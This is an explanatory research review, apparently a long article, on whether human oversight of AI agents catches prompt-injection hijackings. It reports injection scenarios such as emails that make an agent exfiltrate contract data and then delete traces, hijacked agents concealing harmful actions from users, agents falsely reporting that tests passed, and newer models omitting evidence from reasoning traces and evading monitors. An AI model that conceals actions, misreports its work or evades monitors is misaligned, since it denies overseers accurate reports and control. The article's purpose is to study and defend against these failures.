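These rates don't measure the chance that a company's own agent will fall for the next malicious email. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, information a real attacker usually wouldn't have. But even a low rate is a problem for an agent that reads thousands of outside messages.

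The two checks also give some idea of how often a hijacking stayed hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those attacks also passed the check on the response, which gives the overall 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only about 24% of the attacks that triggered the harmful action also passed. Concealment therefore often failed, even when attackers were trying for it. The agent may not have disclosed the attack in all the remaining cases, though, because some scenarios had other criteria that a response could fail.

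None of this measures reasoning traces. The organizers switched off reasoning for every model except Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to make the comparison fair to models that don't have it. Even for these three, the judging model saw the agent's tool calls and visible response but not its reasoning, so an attack could have counted as concealed even if the trace described it openly.

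Dziemian and colleagues left open whether monitoring full traces could detect attacks that leave no sign in the response. They also said they would like to compare raw reasoning with the summaries that vendors provide. That comparison would be particularly useful to companies, since their employees can usually see a summary at most.

When the competition's organizers reran a collection of successful attacks on Kimi K2, about 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off. Reasoning may have helped the model resist, but the difference is modest and comes from one model. These rates also don't measure whether a person reading the reasoning would have noticed the attacks that worked.

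### What agents leave out of their closing messages

Many users read only the agent's final message, in which it reports what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these self-reports with action logs from 5,851 real coding sessions, containing 355,942 tool calls. The sessions came from developers working on their own projects, and the study did not test attacks.

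The study did not test full reasoning traces either. Only 11.5% of the sessions contained any text labeled as the model's thinking, and the typical piece was 40 characters long. The researchers took this as a sign that the software had recorded summaries. Other studies of traces from everyday use will have the same problem.

To measure what the self-reports left out, the researchers used a language model to split each one into separate claims, such as "fixed the login bug". They then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, using file names and commands where possible and a second language-model step for most of the rest. Omission is the share of actions that no claim matched:

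omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

The average was 0.906 across 5,115 sessions. Self-reports therefore mentioned about one action in eleven.

The high omission rate overstates the problem. The typical session had 59 actions and a self-report with four claims, so most actions were bound to go unmentioned. The matching rule also counts most summarized actions as omitted. Suppose the email agent opens 31 messages, moves all 31 and sends two replies. Its self-report, "I sorted 31 messages and answered two about scheduling", makes two claims, which can match at most two of the 64 actions. The omission rate would be 97%, yet most managers would consider the report complete.

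Suppose the agent also forwards the contract messages and deletes the invoice, then sends the manager the same self-report. It has left out the only two actions that matter, but the omission rate is still 97% because the measure counts opening a file the same as deleting one. Only 0.3% of the actions in the coding sessions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, so the average is almost no evidence of whether agents mention irreversible actions.

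The researchers' other main measure, recoverability, tests how well someone could reconstruct the work from the self-report. They gave a language model only the self-report and asked it to list the kinds of action it implied, such as reading files, editing them or running commands. They then scored the list against the log from 0 to 1, with both missing and invented actions lowering the score. The average was 0.20. Because a language model read the self-reports instead of a person, the score describes what the text contains and not how well people interpret it.

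The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in problem sessions, where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Nearly all self-reports are sparse, so a manager can't treat a sparse one as a warning.

A third measure, the share of claims that the log didn't support, failed validation. A language model judged the claims that simple rules couldn't classify, and the researchers then judged 99 of those by hand. The two sets of judgments agreed only 56% of the time, which is barely better than chance given how often each gave each verdict. The model rated 67% of the claims as supported, while the researchers rated 36% as supported. The researchers report that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported by this measure, but rightly draw no conclusion from that number.

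In one hand-checked example, an agent reported that all tests had passed when its log showed no test being run. In another, an agent reported creating a request to merge its code, but its log showed only that it had looked at an automated test run and read some files. The model in each case may have written what it expected to be true, but the action log exposed the error. The failed check, which used a language model to compare self-reports with logs, was much too lenient toward the agent, so any company planning a similar check has reason to be cautious.

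The finding most relevant to hijacking is that the further agents departed from their stated plans, the more their self-reports tended to resemble those plans and the less they resembled the actual work. If a hijacked email agent behaved similarly, its closing message would describe the sorting the manager asked for and omit what the hijacker had it do. That is a guess, because nobody had hijacked the agents in these sessions, and the researchers don't know why the pattern occurs.

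### Traces are becoming less informative

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned in July 2025 that developers could lose the ability to monitor traces. For a while, the evidence was fairly reassuring. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI tested controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its trace contains. The models did surprisingly badly, which OpenAI considered good news because a model that can't control its trace probably can't remove incriminating material from it either.

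GPT-6 Astra did much better at controlling its trace. OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, reports that it followed the instructions in 60.9% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%.

Its traces also contained less evidence of misbehavior. The Stack quotes OpenAI describing "shorter CoTs that often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs". Empty or nearly empty traces became more common too. An employee watching an agent built on such a model would more often see an empty trace panel, as the manager does between message 9 and message 10. OpenAI links the change to the model's greater ability to do tasks without writing its reasoning first, and is confident that changes to the model's architecture didn't cause it.

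In AISI's December results, Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their traces, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI observed these omissions only when it told the models to make them, and 凤凰网 notes that the institute gives no figures for how common they are in ordinary use. In some tests, recent models also avoided detection by monitors more often than earlier ones. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

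OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines the ability to reason without writing and controllability, two properties that should make a model harder to monitor. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing, and some architectural changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks, can increase controllability, as can training on text that other models wrote.

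The finding on reinforcement learning differs from what OpenAI found earlier in the year, when controllability fell as models received more training after the initial stage. It also makes the trend harder to avoid, because developers routinely improve models through better text prediction and reinforcement learning, and may make traces less informative without trying to. OpenAI's researchers expect that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their traces.

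They also describe both measures as imperfect proxies. A model that can keep something out of its trace won't necessarily do so. Across the 12 models in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, the relationship between how well a model followed instructions about its trace and how easy it was to monitor varied with the instruction and the test. For the email agent, models' growing ability to work without writing out their reasoning seems the more serious problem, because it can leave a trace empty even when the model has no tendency to hide anything.

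If a company tested its agent with planted instructions in early 2026 and found them plainly visible in the traces, it can't assume they will still be visible after a model upgrade. It would have to repeat the test, using the same summaries its employees see.

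## Do users read the traces they are shown?

Many users look at an agent's trace some of the time, but few seem to read it closely. Most developers say in surveys that they monitor their agents, but several interviewees describe skipping the displayed reasoning or giving up on it. Recordings of people waiting for an agent show that they spend much of that time on other things. Users also become less attentive as an agent keeps succeeding.

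Nobody appears to have measured how often office workers read an email agent's traces. Most of the evidence comes from software developers, who use agents heavily and can understand more of what they see than most people can. Nearly all of it concerns ordinary work in which no attack took place.

### What developers report

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that 57% of surveyed developers said they watched their agent's output and intervened when needed. They intervened most often because the agent had strayed from the task's intent, scope or direction. That is mildly encouraging for security, since a hijacked agent also strays from its task. But "output" includes much more than reasoning, and developers can intervene only when they notice a problem.

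Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked more directly about reasoning. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about how they handle agents' permission requests, then surveyed 115 practitioners. In the survey, 67% said they check the agent's reasoning trace, logs or record of steps. The question didn't separate the three or ask how often people check them, so someone who opens a log after a crash counts the same as someone who reads every line.

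Several interviewees said they skip the reasoning or stop partway because it is too long or takes too much time or attention. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes cut back on reading it or skip it for reasons like these. One interviewee felt that following the agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". Another had seen the reasoning disappear once the final answer arrived, so it could not be read later.

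Respondents could choose several answers about how they oversee agents. About 69% interrupt or redirect the agent when necessary, 52% check the result at the end, and 40% let the agent run with little active monitoring. About 70% pay more attention when the work is important or risky, and 32% pay less once the agent has proved reliable. One interviewee said that with a deadline three hours away, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

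These answers are self-reported, and people rarely overstate how careless they are. The sample may also be unusually wary, since about 59% of those asked said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. The manager with the email agent has given it that access.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarize earlier research with similar results, in which seventeen developers described their oversight in interviews as spot-checking and rules of thumb rather than full review.

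### Where attention goes during a run

Agents often take a minute or two on each step of a conversation. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users at a large technology company about what they do while they wait. Ten said they often watch the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and eleven said they switch to another work task, so most evidently do both at different times. Seven mentioned their phones or social media.

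Watching sometimes helped, as when one person noticed an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But the interviewees mostly found the traces illegible, and one who watched for a run to finish said they missed the ending "all the time". An interviewee without a technical background couldn't evaluate the agent's work at all and said, "I basically trust it." Most employees with an email agent probably have technical knowledge closer to that person's than to an engineer's.

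The researchers then built an alternative called Sidecar, a side chat that reads the agent's run and picks out decisions the user never specified and ideas worth exploring. They tested it with 16 people, who made short videos or simple web tools both with and without it. Participants left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits without Sidecar, compared with 7 of 63 waits with it. They spent 35% of the waiting time on other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. The typical wait lasted just over a minute in both conditions.

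The 35% doesn't count time in other applications or on a phone, so it misses some inattention. One participant, for example, picked up a phone while the agent was still on screen. But participants' attention wandered much more while they made videos, when the screen showed little except a spinner, than while they built web tools, when they could watch a trace and the code being written. A visible trace may therefore hold some people's attention, at least for a minute.

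Six participants used Sidecar to catch unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. That suggests people will look at a short list of choices even when they won't search a trace for them. However, the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale. Many participants also said they watched Sidecar instead of the code in the main chat, so it replaced some of their direct checking. The sessions lasted about an hour, and five people mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest. Nobody tested whether Sidecar would pick out a planted instruction.

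Recordings of longer coding sessions show a similar spread. *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) recorded the screens of ten experienced developers who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, for up to two and a quarter hours, and sorted them into four groups by performance and understanding. The groups spent between 11% and 38% of their time monitoring the agent as it worked, though the 38% group had only one member. The average across all ten was about 19%. One of the strongest performers, whose code passed 112 of 136 tests, admitted afterward to not having really looked at any files.

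Qiao and colleagues warn that a participant may have the pane open but be looking elsewhere. The developers also knew researchers were recording them, which tends to make people more diligent.

### When watching is the whole job

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 22 people no competing work while they watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that used websites on a person's behalf. The websites contained manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked to share personal data or an extra item slipped into a shopping cart. Half the screen described the agent's steps in text, and the other half showed the web page. Participants could pause the recording, or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

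Manipulative pages resemble indirect prompt injection in that an outsider designs them to steer the agent. But they push the agent toward a bad choice within its task, while an injection can give it a new task.

Participants struggled to follow both halves of the screen even though they had nothing else to do. Eight said they switched back and forth and often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen said the text described only what the agent was doing, so they had to guess why it had made a choice. Several looked only at the item or tab the agent had selected and missed manipulation elsewhere on the page. A fuller reasoning trace might have explained the agent's choices, but participants would have had more to read in the same few seconds.

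Participants still avoided more of the manipulation when overseeing Operator than when doing the tasks themselves. Tang and colleagues report an improvement on 14 of the 16 tasks, but in their results, scores were higher on ten, tied on four and lower on two. The agent itself probably explains some of the improvement, because the researchers chose it for having resisted manipulation best on its own. Participants also often stopped a task because something looked off, without identifying the manipulation.

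When the agent paused to ask for confirmation, for example before placing an order, participants almost always examined the action. This may be the most useful observation for a company. Between those pauses, participants mostly accepted what the agent did. But each person oversaw only eight tasks, and people who face such requests all day behave differently.

### What people do with approval prompts

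Coding agents often ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

A high approval rate can be consistent with careful reading, because a careful reader will approve nearly every request if nearly all of them are harmless. Users are more selective with plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presents for approval. A plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, which could explain part of the difference in rejection rates.

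Anthropic also commissioned an experiment that tested attention more directly. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task with the agent. Partway through, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

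The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting real files might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check. But the test was easier than spotting an attack in a trace. The command was plainly dangerous, and testers had to answer the prompt before the work could continue. A trace scrolls past without requiring a response, so a user can miss the one important line.

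*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) describes a smaller experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, some of which went beyond the task. It reports that participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic says that 62% of Claude Code users have used a mode that skips permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users grant more freedom. OpenAI found in its internal traffic that a sizable minority of users had allowed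 every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent do nearly anything a program can do. OpenAI also says that some users approve commands without fully understanding them, because of fatigue, lack of expertise or both.

### Why people stop reading

Suppose the email agent handles 31 messages and writes 60 words of reasoning about each. At a typical adult reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the manager would need nearly eight minutes to read the whole trace, perhaps as long as sorting the inbox by hand.

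Raw traces are also unpleasant to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) paid 100 people to rate four kinds of reasoning text, with 25 people assigned to each. One group read traces from DeepSeek's R1 model, and another read summaries of those traces, written by a second model in under 100 words. On five-point scales, readers of the raw traces rated mental demand at 4.65 and frustration at 4.58, compared with 2.87 and 2.04 for readers of the summaries. Of the four kinds, the raw traces also got the lowest ratings for how easy the steps were to follow.

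These traces came from question answering, and each reader saw only five examples. An agent's trace also contains tool results and changes of direction, so it is probably no easier to read. Summaries clearly help people read, so they may make users more likely to look, though a problem is less likely to show up in a summary than in the full trace.

People also delegate in order to stop paying attention. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. The research for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with 12 interviews about everyday AI use, and one interviewee described watching YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. This is reasonable, because an employee who reads every trace loses much of the benefit of having an agent and, on nearly every run, gains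 nothing from reading it.

Repeated success makes checking seem even less worthwhile. Another of the 12 interviewees said they examined the system's work at first but became "mindless" once it was clearly doing a good job. Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes produced flawed code. Some flaws caused a visible failure, while others passed the automatic checks and took closer inspection to find.

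When a hidden flaw came immediately after a visible failure, participants found it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they found it in 1 of 11, though this figure is imprecise because it comes from only six people. Overall, participants found hidden flaws about equally often before and after seeing a visible failure (39% and 40%), which suggests that any boost to vigilance wears off quickly. Participants were checking code for ordinary errors, not reading traces. But a manager whose email agent works well may go weeks without a reminder that it can fail.

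### Older experiments on warnings and rare targets

Security researchers met the same problem with app permissions long before AI agents. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied whether people read the list of permissions that Android phones showed them before they installed an app. In both an online survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25, only 17% of participants paid attention to the list during installation. Of the survey respondents, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

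Android users installing an app were in a similar position to users with a trace panel, since both see technical text when they want to do something else. The Android permission list was much shorter than a trace, though, and users had to go past it to install the app, which suggests that they would read traces less often. But a trace describes the user's own task, which gives people a reason to read it that a permission list doesn't.

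People heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt analyzed more than 25 million browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a quarter of its malware and phishing warnings and about a tenth of Firefox's. These warnings filled the page, described a danger and required a deliberate click to continue. The result therefore supports interrupting users with a specific warning, which a trace panel doesn't do.

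Even good warnings become less effective with repetition, an effect psychologists call habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) combined brain imaging and eye tracking over a five-day working week and found that attention to repeated warnings declined from day to day, with partial recovery overnight. In a separate three-week field experiment, phone users heeded permission warnings less and less as they installed more apps. Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline. Traces vary from run to run, which might slow habituation, but the panel that displays them looks the same every time and almost always contains nothing that requires action.

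People also miss more of what is rare, even when they are looking for it. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures of objects, a task loosely modeled on screening luggage. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. They gave up on each picture sooner when tools were rare.

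Some of those misses were probably hasty key presses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that volunteers missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their previous answer. A manager who approves the email agent's action and realizes a second later what it was about to do can't take the approval back.

The tendency to search less when there is rarely anything to find probably applies to traces too, although the specific numbers don't. Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers knew what a tool looked like and had to give an answer for every picture, whereas a manager doesn't know what form an attack will take and isn't asked for a verdict after each run. Attacks may also be much rarer than one in a hundred. If an injection succeeded in one run out of 10,000, and each manager ran the email agent twice a day for 250 working days a year, a company with 1,000 managers would have about 50 hijacked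 runs a year. A single manager would meet one about every 20 years, so almost everyone who needed to spot an attack would be seeing one for the first time.

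## Do users who check an agent's work catch errors and attacks?

In recent experiments, people who had good reason to check an agent's work caught about 40% to 65% of its errors. People did much worse at spotting hijacked agents. Those who hadn't been told to expect an attack noticed something odd in fewer than one task in ten, or one in four if they got an alert that interrupted their work. The experiments used different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder attacks are to spot than errors.

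None of these results shows what a trace display adds, because nobody appears to have tested one against an attack.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would plant a prompt injection in the email agent's inbox, show the reasoning trace to a random half of the users, and compare how often each half stops the theft. No published study seems to do this, although several come close.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), security analysts sorted suspicious emails with or without an agent's verdicts and explanations. For some malicious emails, the researchers switched the verdict to "harmless" and attached a plausible justification, as a hijacked agent might. But the analysts who saw explanations also saw verdicts, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. The agent also only gave advice, and nobody had hijacked it.

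In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talk to a manipulative chatbot, with or without on-screen flags that name its tactics and hidden incentives. The flags are much more explicit than a typical reasoning trace, and the chatbot, unlike an agent, can only talk.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies harm that builds up over several steps. For example, an email agent might be allowed to save contract messages in a folder and to share folders with suppliers, but doing both would leak the contract. Reviewers saw the same evidence either as a log or on a screen organized around what the pending action would cause. Reviewers who used the screen approved fewer unsafe actions, understood more and decided faster, although the sample was too small to be sure of the difference in approvals. Both groups saw the evidence, so the study compares ways of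 presenting a record but doesn't test whether showing one helps.

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 people used an agent that let them inspect and change each step as it worked. They caught errors they would have missed by reviewing only the finished spreadsheet. These were ordinary errors rather than attacks, and the users did much more than watch. Tang and colleagues used hostile web pages, but they compared people overseeing an agent with people working alone.

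The rest of the evidence is therefore indirect. Most of it concerns whether people who look at a problem recognize it, which is the third link in the chain.

### Judging whether an agent's answer is right

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent can browse the web, run code and handle files. Its trace shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. It is closer to a detailed trace summary combined with an action log than to a raw reasoning trace. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew about agents. None of the studies involved an attack.

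In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They got a wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer.

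The one failed pizza order is especially relevant to security because the participant believed a false entry in the trace. They read that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. Another participant noticed that the agent was getting aquarium prices from an unofficial website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

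The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished run:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions
- a short written explanation, with links to the supporting screenshots
- a "specification", which listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed

Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart (9 of 23 judgments), 52% with the linked explanation (12 of 23) and 65% with the specification (15 of 23). With so few judgments, a few different ones would noticeably change the results. Each design was also tested on different questions, some of which may have been easier than others.

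Participants also took longer with the specification, spending about nine minutes on each wrong answer compared with about five with the linked explanation, though both times include thinking aloud. They returned to the original trace more often with the specification than with the other designs, and some of the specification's advantage may come from that extra checking.

For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the standard trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the standard trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

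| Measure | Standard trace | With specification | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (about −1.5 to 0.1) |
| Confidence overall, out of 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
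| Confidence when they missed an error, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size is the difference between the interfaces divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The interval for accuracy includes both a moderate loss and a large gain. Only the interval for confidence in missed errors excludes zero, and it barely does. That interval is probably too narrow, because its calculation treats repeated judgments by the same person as independent.

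For a detective control, the detection rate matters more than overall accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't report that rate separately, but their percentages and average scores imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. Participants wrongly rejected two correct answers with the standard trace and none with the specification, which seems to account for all of the small gain in accuracy.

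Every group had a trace, so the study can't show whether people judge better with one than with the answer alone. Many participants also used the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the differences between groups. Fewer people would do that in everyday use, as several participants acknowledged.

The specification would probably do little against the invoice attack. The manager asked the email agent to sort the inbox and answer scheduling messages, and the hijacked agent does both while also sending the contract messages to an outside address. Every requirement on the list would still get a green check mark. A useful list would also have to include actions the manager never asked for.

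The researchers wrote their list by hand but deliberately followed the agent's account, so if the trace wrongly described a step as complete, the list did too. If a real product built its list from a hijacked agent's trace, the list could repeat the attacker's version of events and show it as checked off.

### Looking in the wrong place

People can put real effort into a check and still miss the problem. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 participants each use a coding agent to write six short Python functions. For two of the six, the agent's code passed the automatic checks despite containing a hidden flaw. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing those checks didn't guarantee correct code. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden flaws with usable results.

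In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required check, such as by rerunning an example or asking the agent to review its work. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the flaw. They understood the evidence in 30 cases and fixed the flaw in 26. They fixed two more flaws without a targeted test. Most of the unfixed flaws therefore remained because participants' checks were too general to reveal them.

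In one task, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to consider what could go wrong with this particular function.

A manager who skims an email agent's trace for anything odd is making a general check. A more specific check would compare everyone the agent wrote to with the people it had reason to contact. The manager could do that from the action log without reading the trace.

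Participants were usually confident even when they left the flaw unfixed, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those 43 cases (79%). Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the flaw and 3.5 when they didn't. They also spent almost twice as long on tasks where they fixed the flaw (10.8 minutes) as on tasks where they didn't (5.8 minutes). A company would learn more by asking employees what they checked in an agent's work than by asking whether they are confident in it.

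Halfway through, participants saw how well their first three solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of the hidden flaws in the second half, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to make an extra check, but they chose their checks better and interpreted the results better. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Even so, the result is encouraging for training, provided that employees get feedback on problems they missed, since in ordinary work they may never find out that they missed a hijacking.

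By contrast, the extra vigilance that followed a visible failure seems to have faded after a single correct task, even when the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

The detection rate also depended heavily on the flaw. Participants fixed 75% of the refund errors but only 8% of the errors in a task about merging overlapping class times, so the 39% average is a poor guide to how often people would catch any particular kind of problem. An injection also differs from all six flaws. Those were present in the code that participants received, but the sorted inbox shows no sign that the contract messages were stolen.

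### Following the agent's reasoning

A trace might help people catch problems if they could follow how one step led to another. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a trace influenced a later one.

They started with traces from two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which had solved simple school mathematics problems. The researchers chose a "target" sentence in a trace, removed one earlier sentence, left everything else in place, and had the model write the target again. If the new sentence meant something different, they counted the removed sentence as an influence. In symbols, sentence c influences sentence t when

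M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s꜀)

M is the model's next sentence, q is the problem, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ are the sentences before the target, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The researchers set the model to always output its most likely next word, so random variation couldn't cause a change.

Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed the trace up to the target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants saw how the target would change without the influential sentence. They could earn a bonus for a high score.

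On average, participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The best participant scored 48%. Choosing the most popular answer to each question would have scored 40%. Participants averaged about 52 seconds per question, and taking longer didn't help. They scored 38% on DeepSeek's traces and 21% on Qwen's, so accuracy also depends on the model.

This is good evidence that readers can't reconstruct how a model uses its own text, but weaker evidence about whether they can spot an attack. In an example from the paper, a model is working out how far someone runs in a week. The sentence that influenced "Each sprint is 60 meters" was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When the researchers removed it, the model wrote about what to find first instead. But a reader wouldn't need that sentence to judge the solution.

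A manager reading the email agent's trace has an easier job if the trace explicitly mentions the planted instruction. The result matters more when the trace describes the forwarding as part of processing the invoice. The manager then has to work out where the idea of forwarding came from, and a plausible explanation of how the trace's sentences connect could easily be wrong.

Participants in the second Magentic-UI study who accepted a wrong answer tended to explain that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. But seeing the process also helped some participants find errors, and several found the results confusing without it, so hiding it isn't an obvious solution.

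### Working with a hijacked agent

The study by Li and colleagues comes closest to the situation a security control has to handle. They built HAT-Lab, a platform where people do realistic tasks with agents that the researchers have compromised. They recruited 303 people online, about 39% of them IT or technical workers, and gave each person three of nine scenarios. The instructions emphasized getting the task done and didn't mention that the study was about security.

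Five scenarios use indirect prompt injection. In one, hidden text in a résumé makes a recruiting agent overrate the candidate. In another, a tampered questionnaire leads a medical agent to report a dangerously high depression score. The other four scenarios involve corrupted agent memory or tools. For example, a travel agent adds $10 to a competitor's fare, and a secretary agent mentions someone's heart surgery in a flight booking.

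The email scenario is nearly the same as the invoice attack. A malicious message makes the agent collect personal information from other emails and send it to the attacker. The agent then deletes both the malicious message and its own reply.

Each participant got one of three kinds of warning: a single notice at the start, a small reminder beside every reply from the agent, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious. In the questionnaire for each task, participants reported whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

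| Warning | Everyone | Technical experts | Other participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside each reply | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Alert that interrupts | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

The researchers counted "unsure" as noticing, which raised these percentages. Only 2.7% of participants correctly described the attack when they had seen just the notice. The figure for the alert seems to be 17.2%, although the paper labels the two numbers inconsistently. The questionnaire went on to reveal the attack. If participants filled it in between tasks, they started the next one knowing what to look for, which would have raised the percentages further.

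The paper also reports inconsistent group sizes. It describes random assignment to balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its results table lists groups of 183, 60 and 60. Both sets total 303. The published percentages fit the second set if each person counts once for each of their three tasks. For example, 8.6% would be 47 of 549 tasks. Equal random assignment would almost never put 183 people in one group, so the researchers may not have assigned people the way they describe. If the people who got the alert differed in other ways from those who saw only the notice, those differences may explain some of the gap between 8.6% and 25%.

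Counting tasks instead of people also explains why the paper gives a higher figure elsewhere, reporting that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack. That would be the share of participants who spotted something in at least one of their three tasks, while 8.6% is the share of tasks in which participants with only the notice did. The paper's summary describes the 8.6% as a share of participants, which makes them seem less likely to notice an attack than they were.

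Every scenario contained an attack, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. Some people might also have reported something odd about a healthy agent, so participants' ability to tell hijacked agents from healthy ones could be even lower than the table suggests.

HAT-Lab recorded the agents' reasoning traces in the background but didn't test the effect of showing them to users. Its results show how much people notice under different warnings. A visible trace might have helped people notice more, particularly when the agent's output looked normal.

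### Technical expertise

Li and colleagues call technical experts' lower scores the "expert's paradox", and suggest that experts focus on the quality of the agent's work and take its integrity for granted. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Across all three kinds of warning, experts noticed something in about 12% of tasks and other participants in about 15%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap was larger in one coding scenario where an agent recommended a malicious software package. None of the experts noticed anything, compared with 8.1% of the others.

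Expertise seemed to help people check code for errors. In the coding experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden flaws, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. A background in science or engineering did not help people follow the mathematics traces in Levy and colleagues' test.

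Expertise in a subject probably helps people judge an agent's work once they decide to examine it, but it helps them less in suspecting that someone has hijacked the agent. A company shouldn't assume that its engineers can supervise agents safely without further protection just because they understand the technology.

### What an interrupting alert can do

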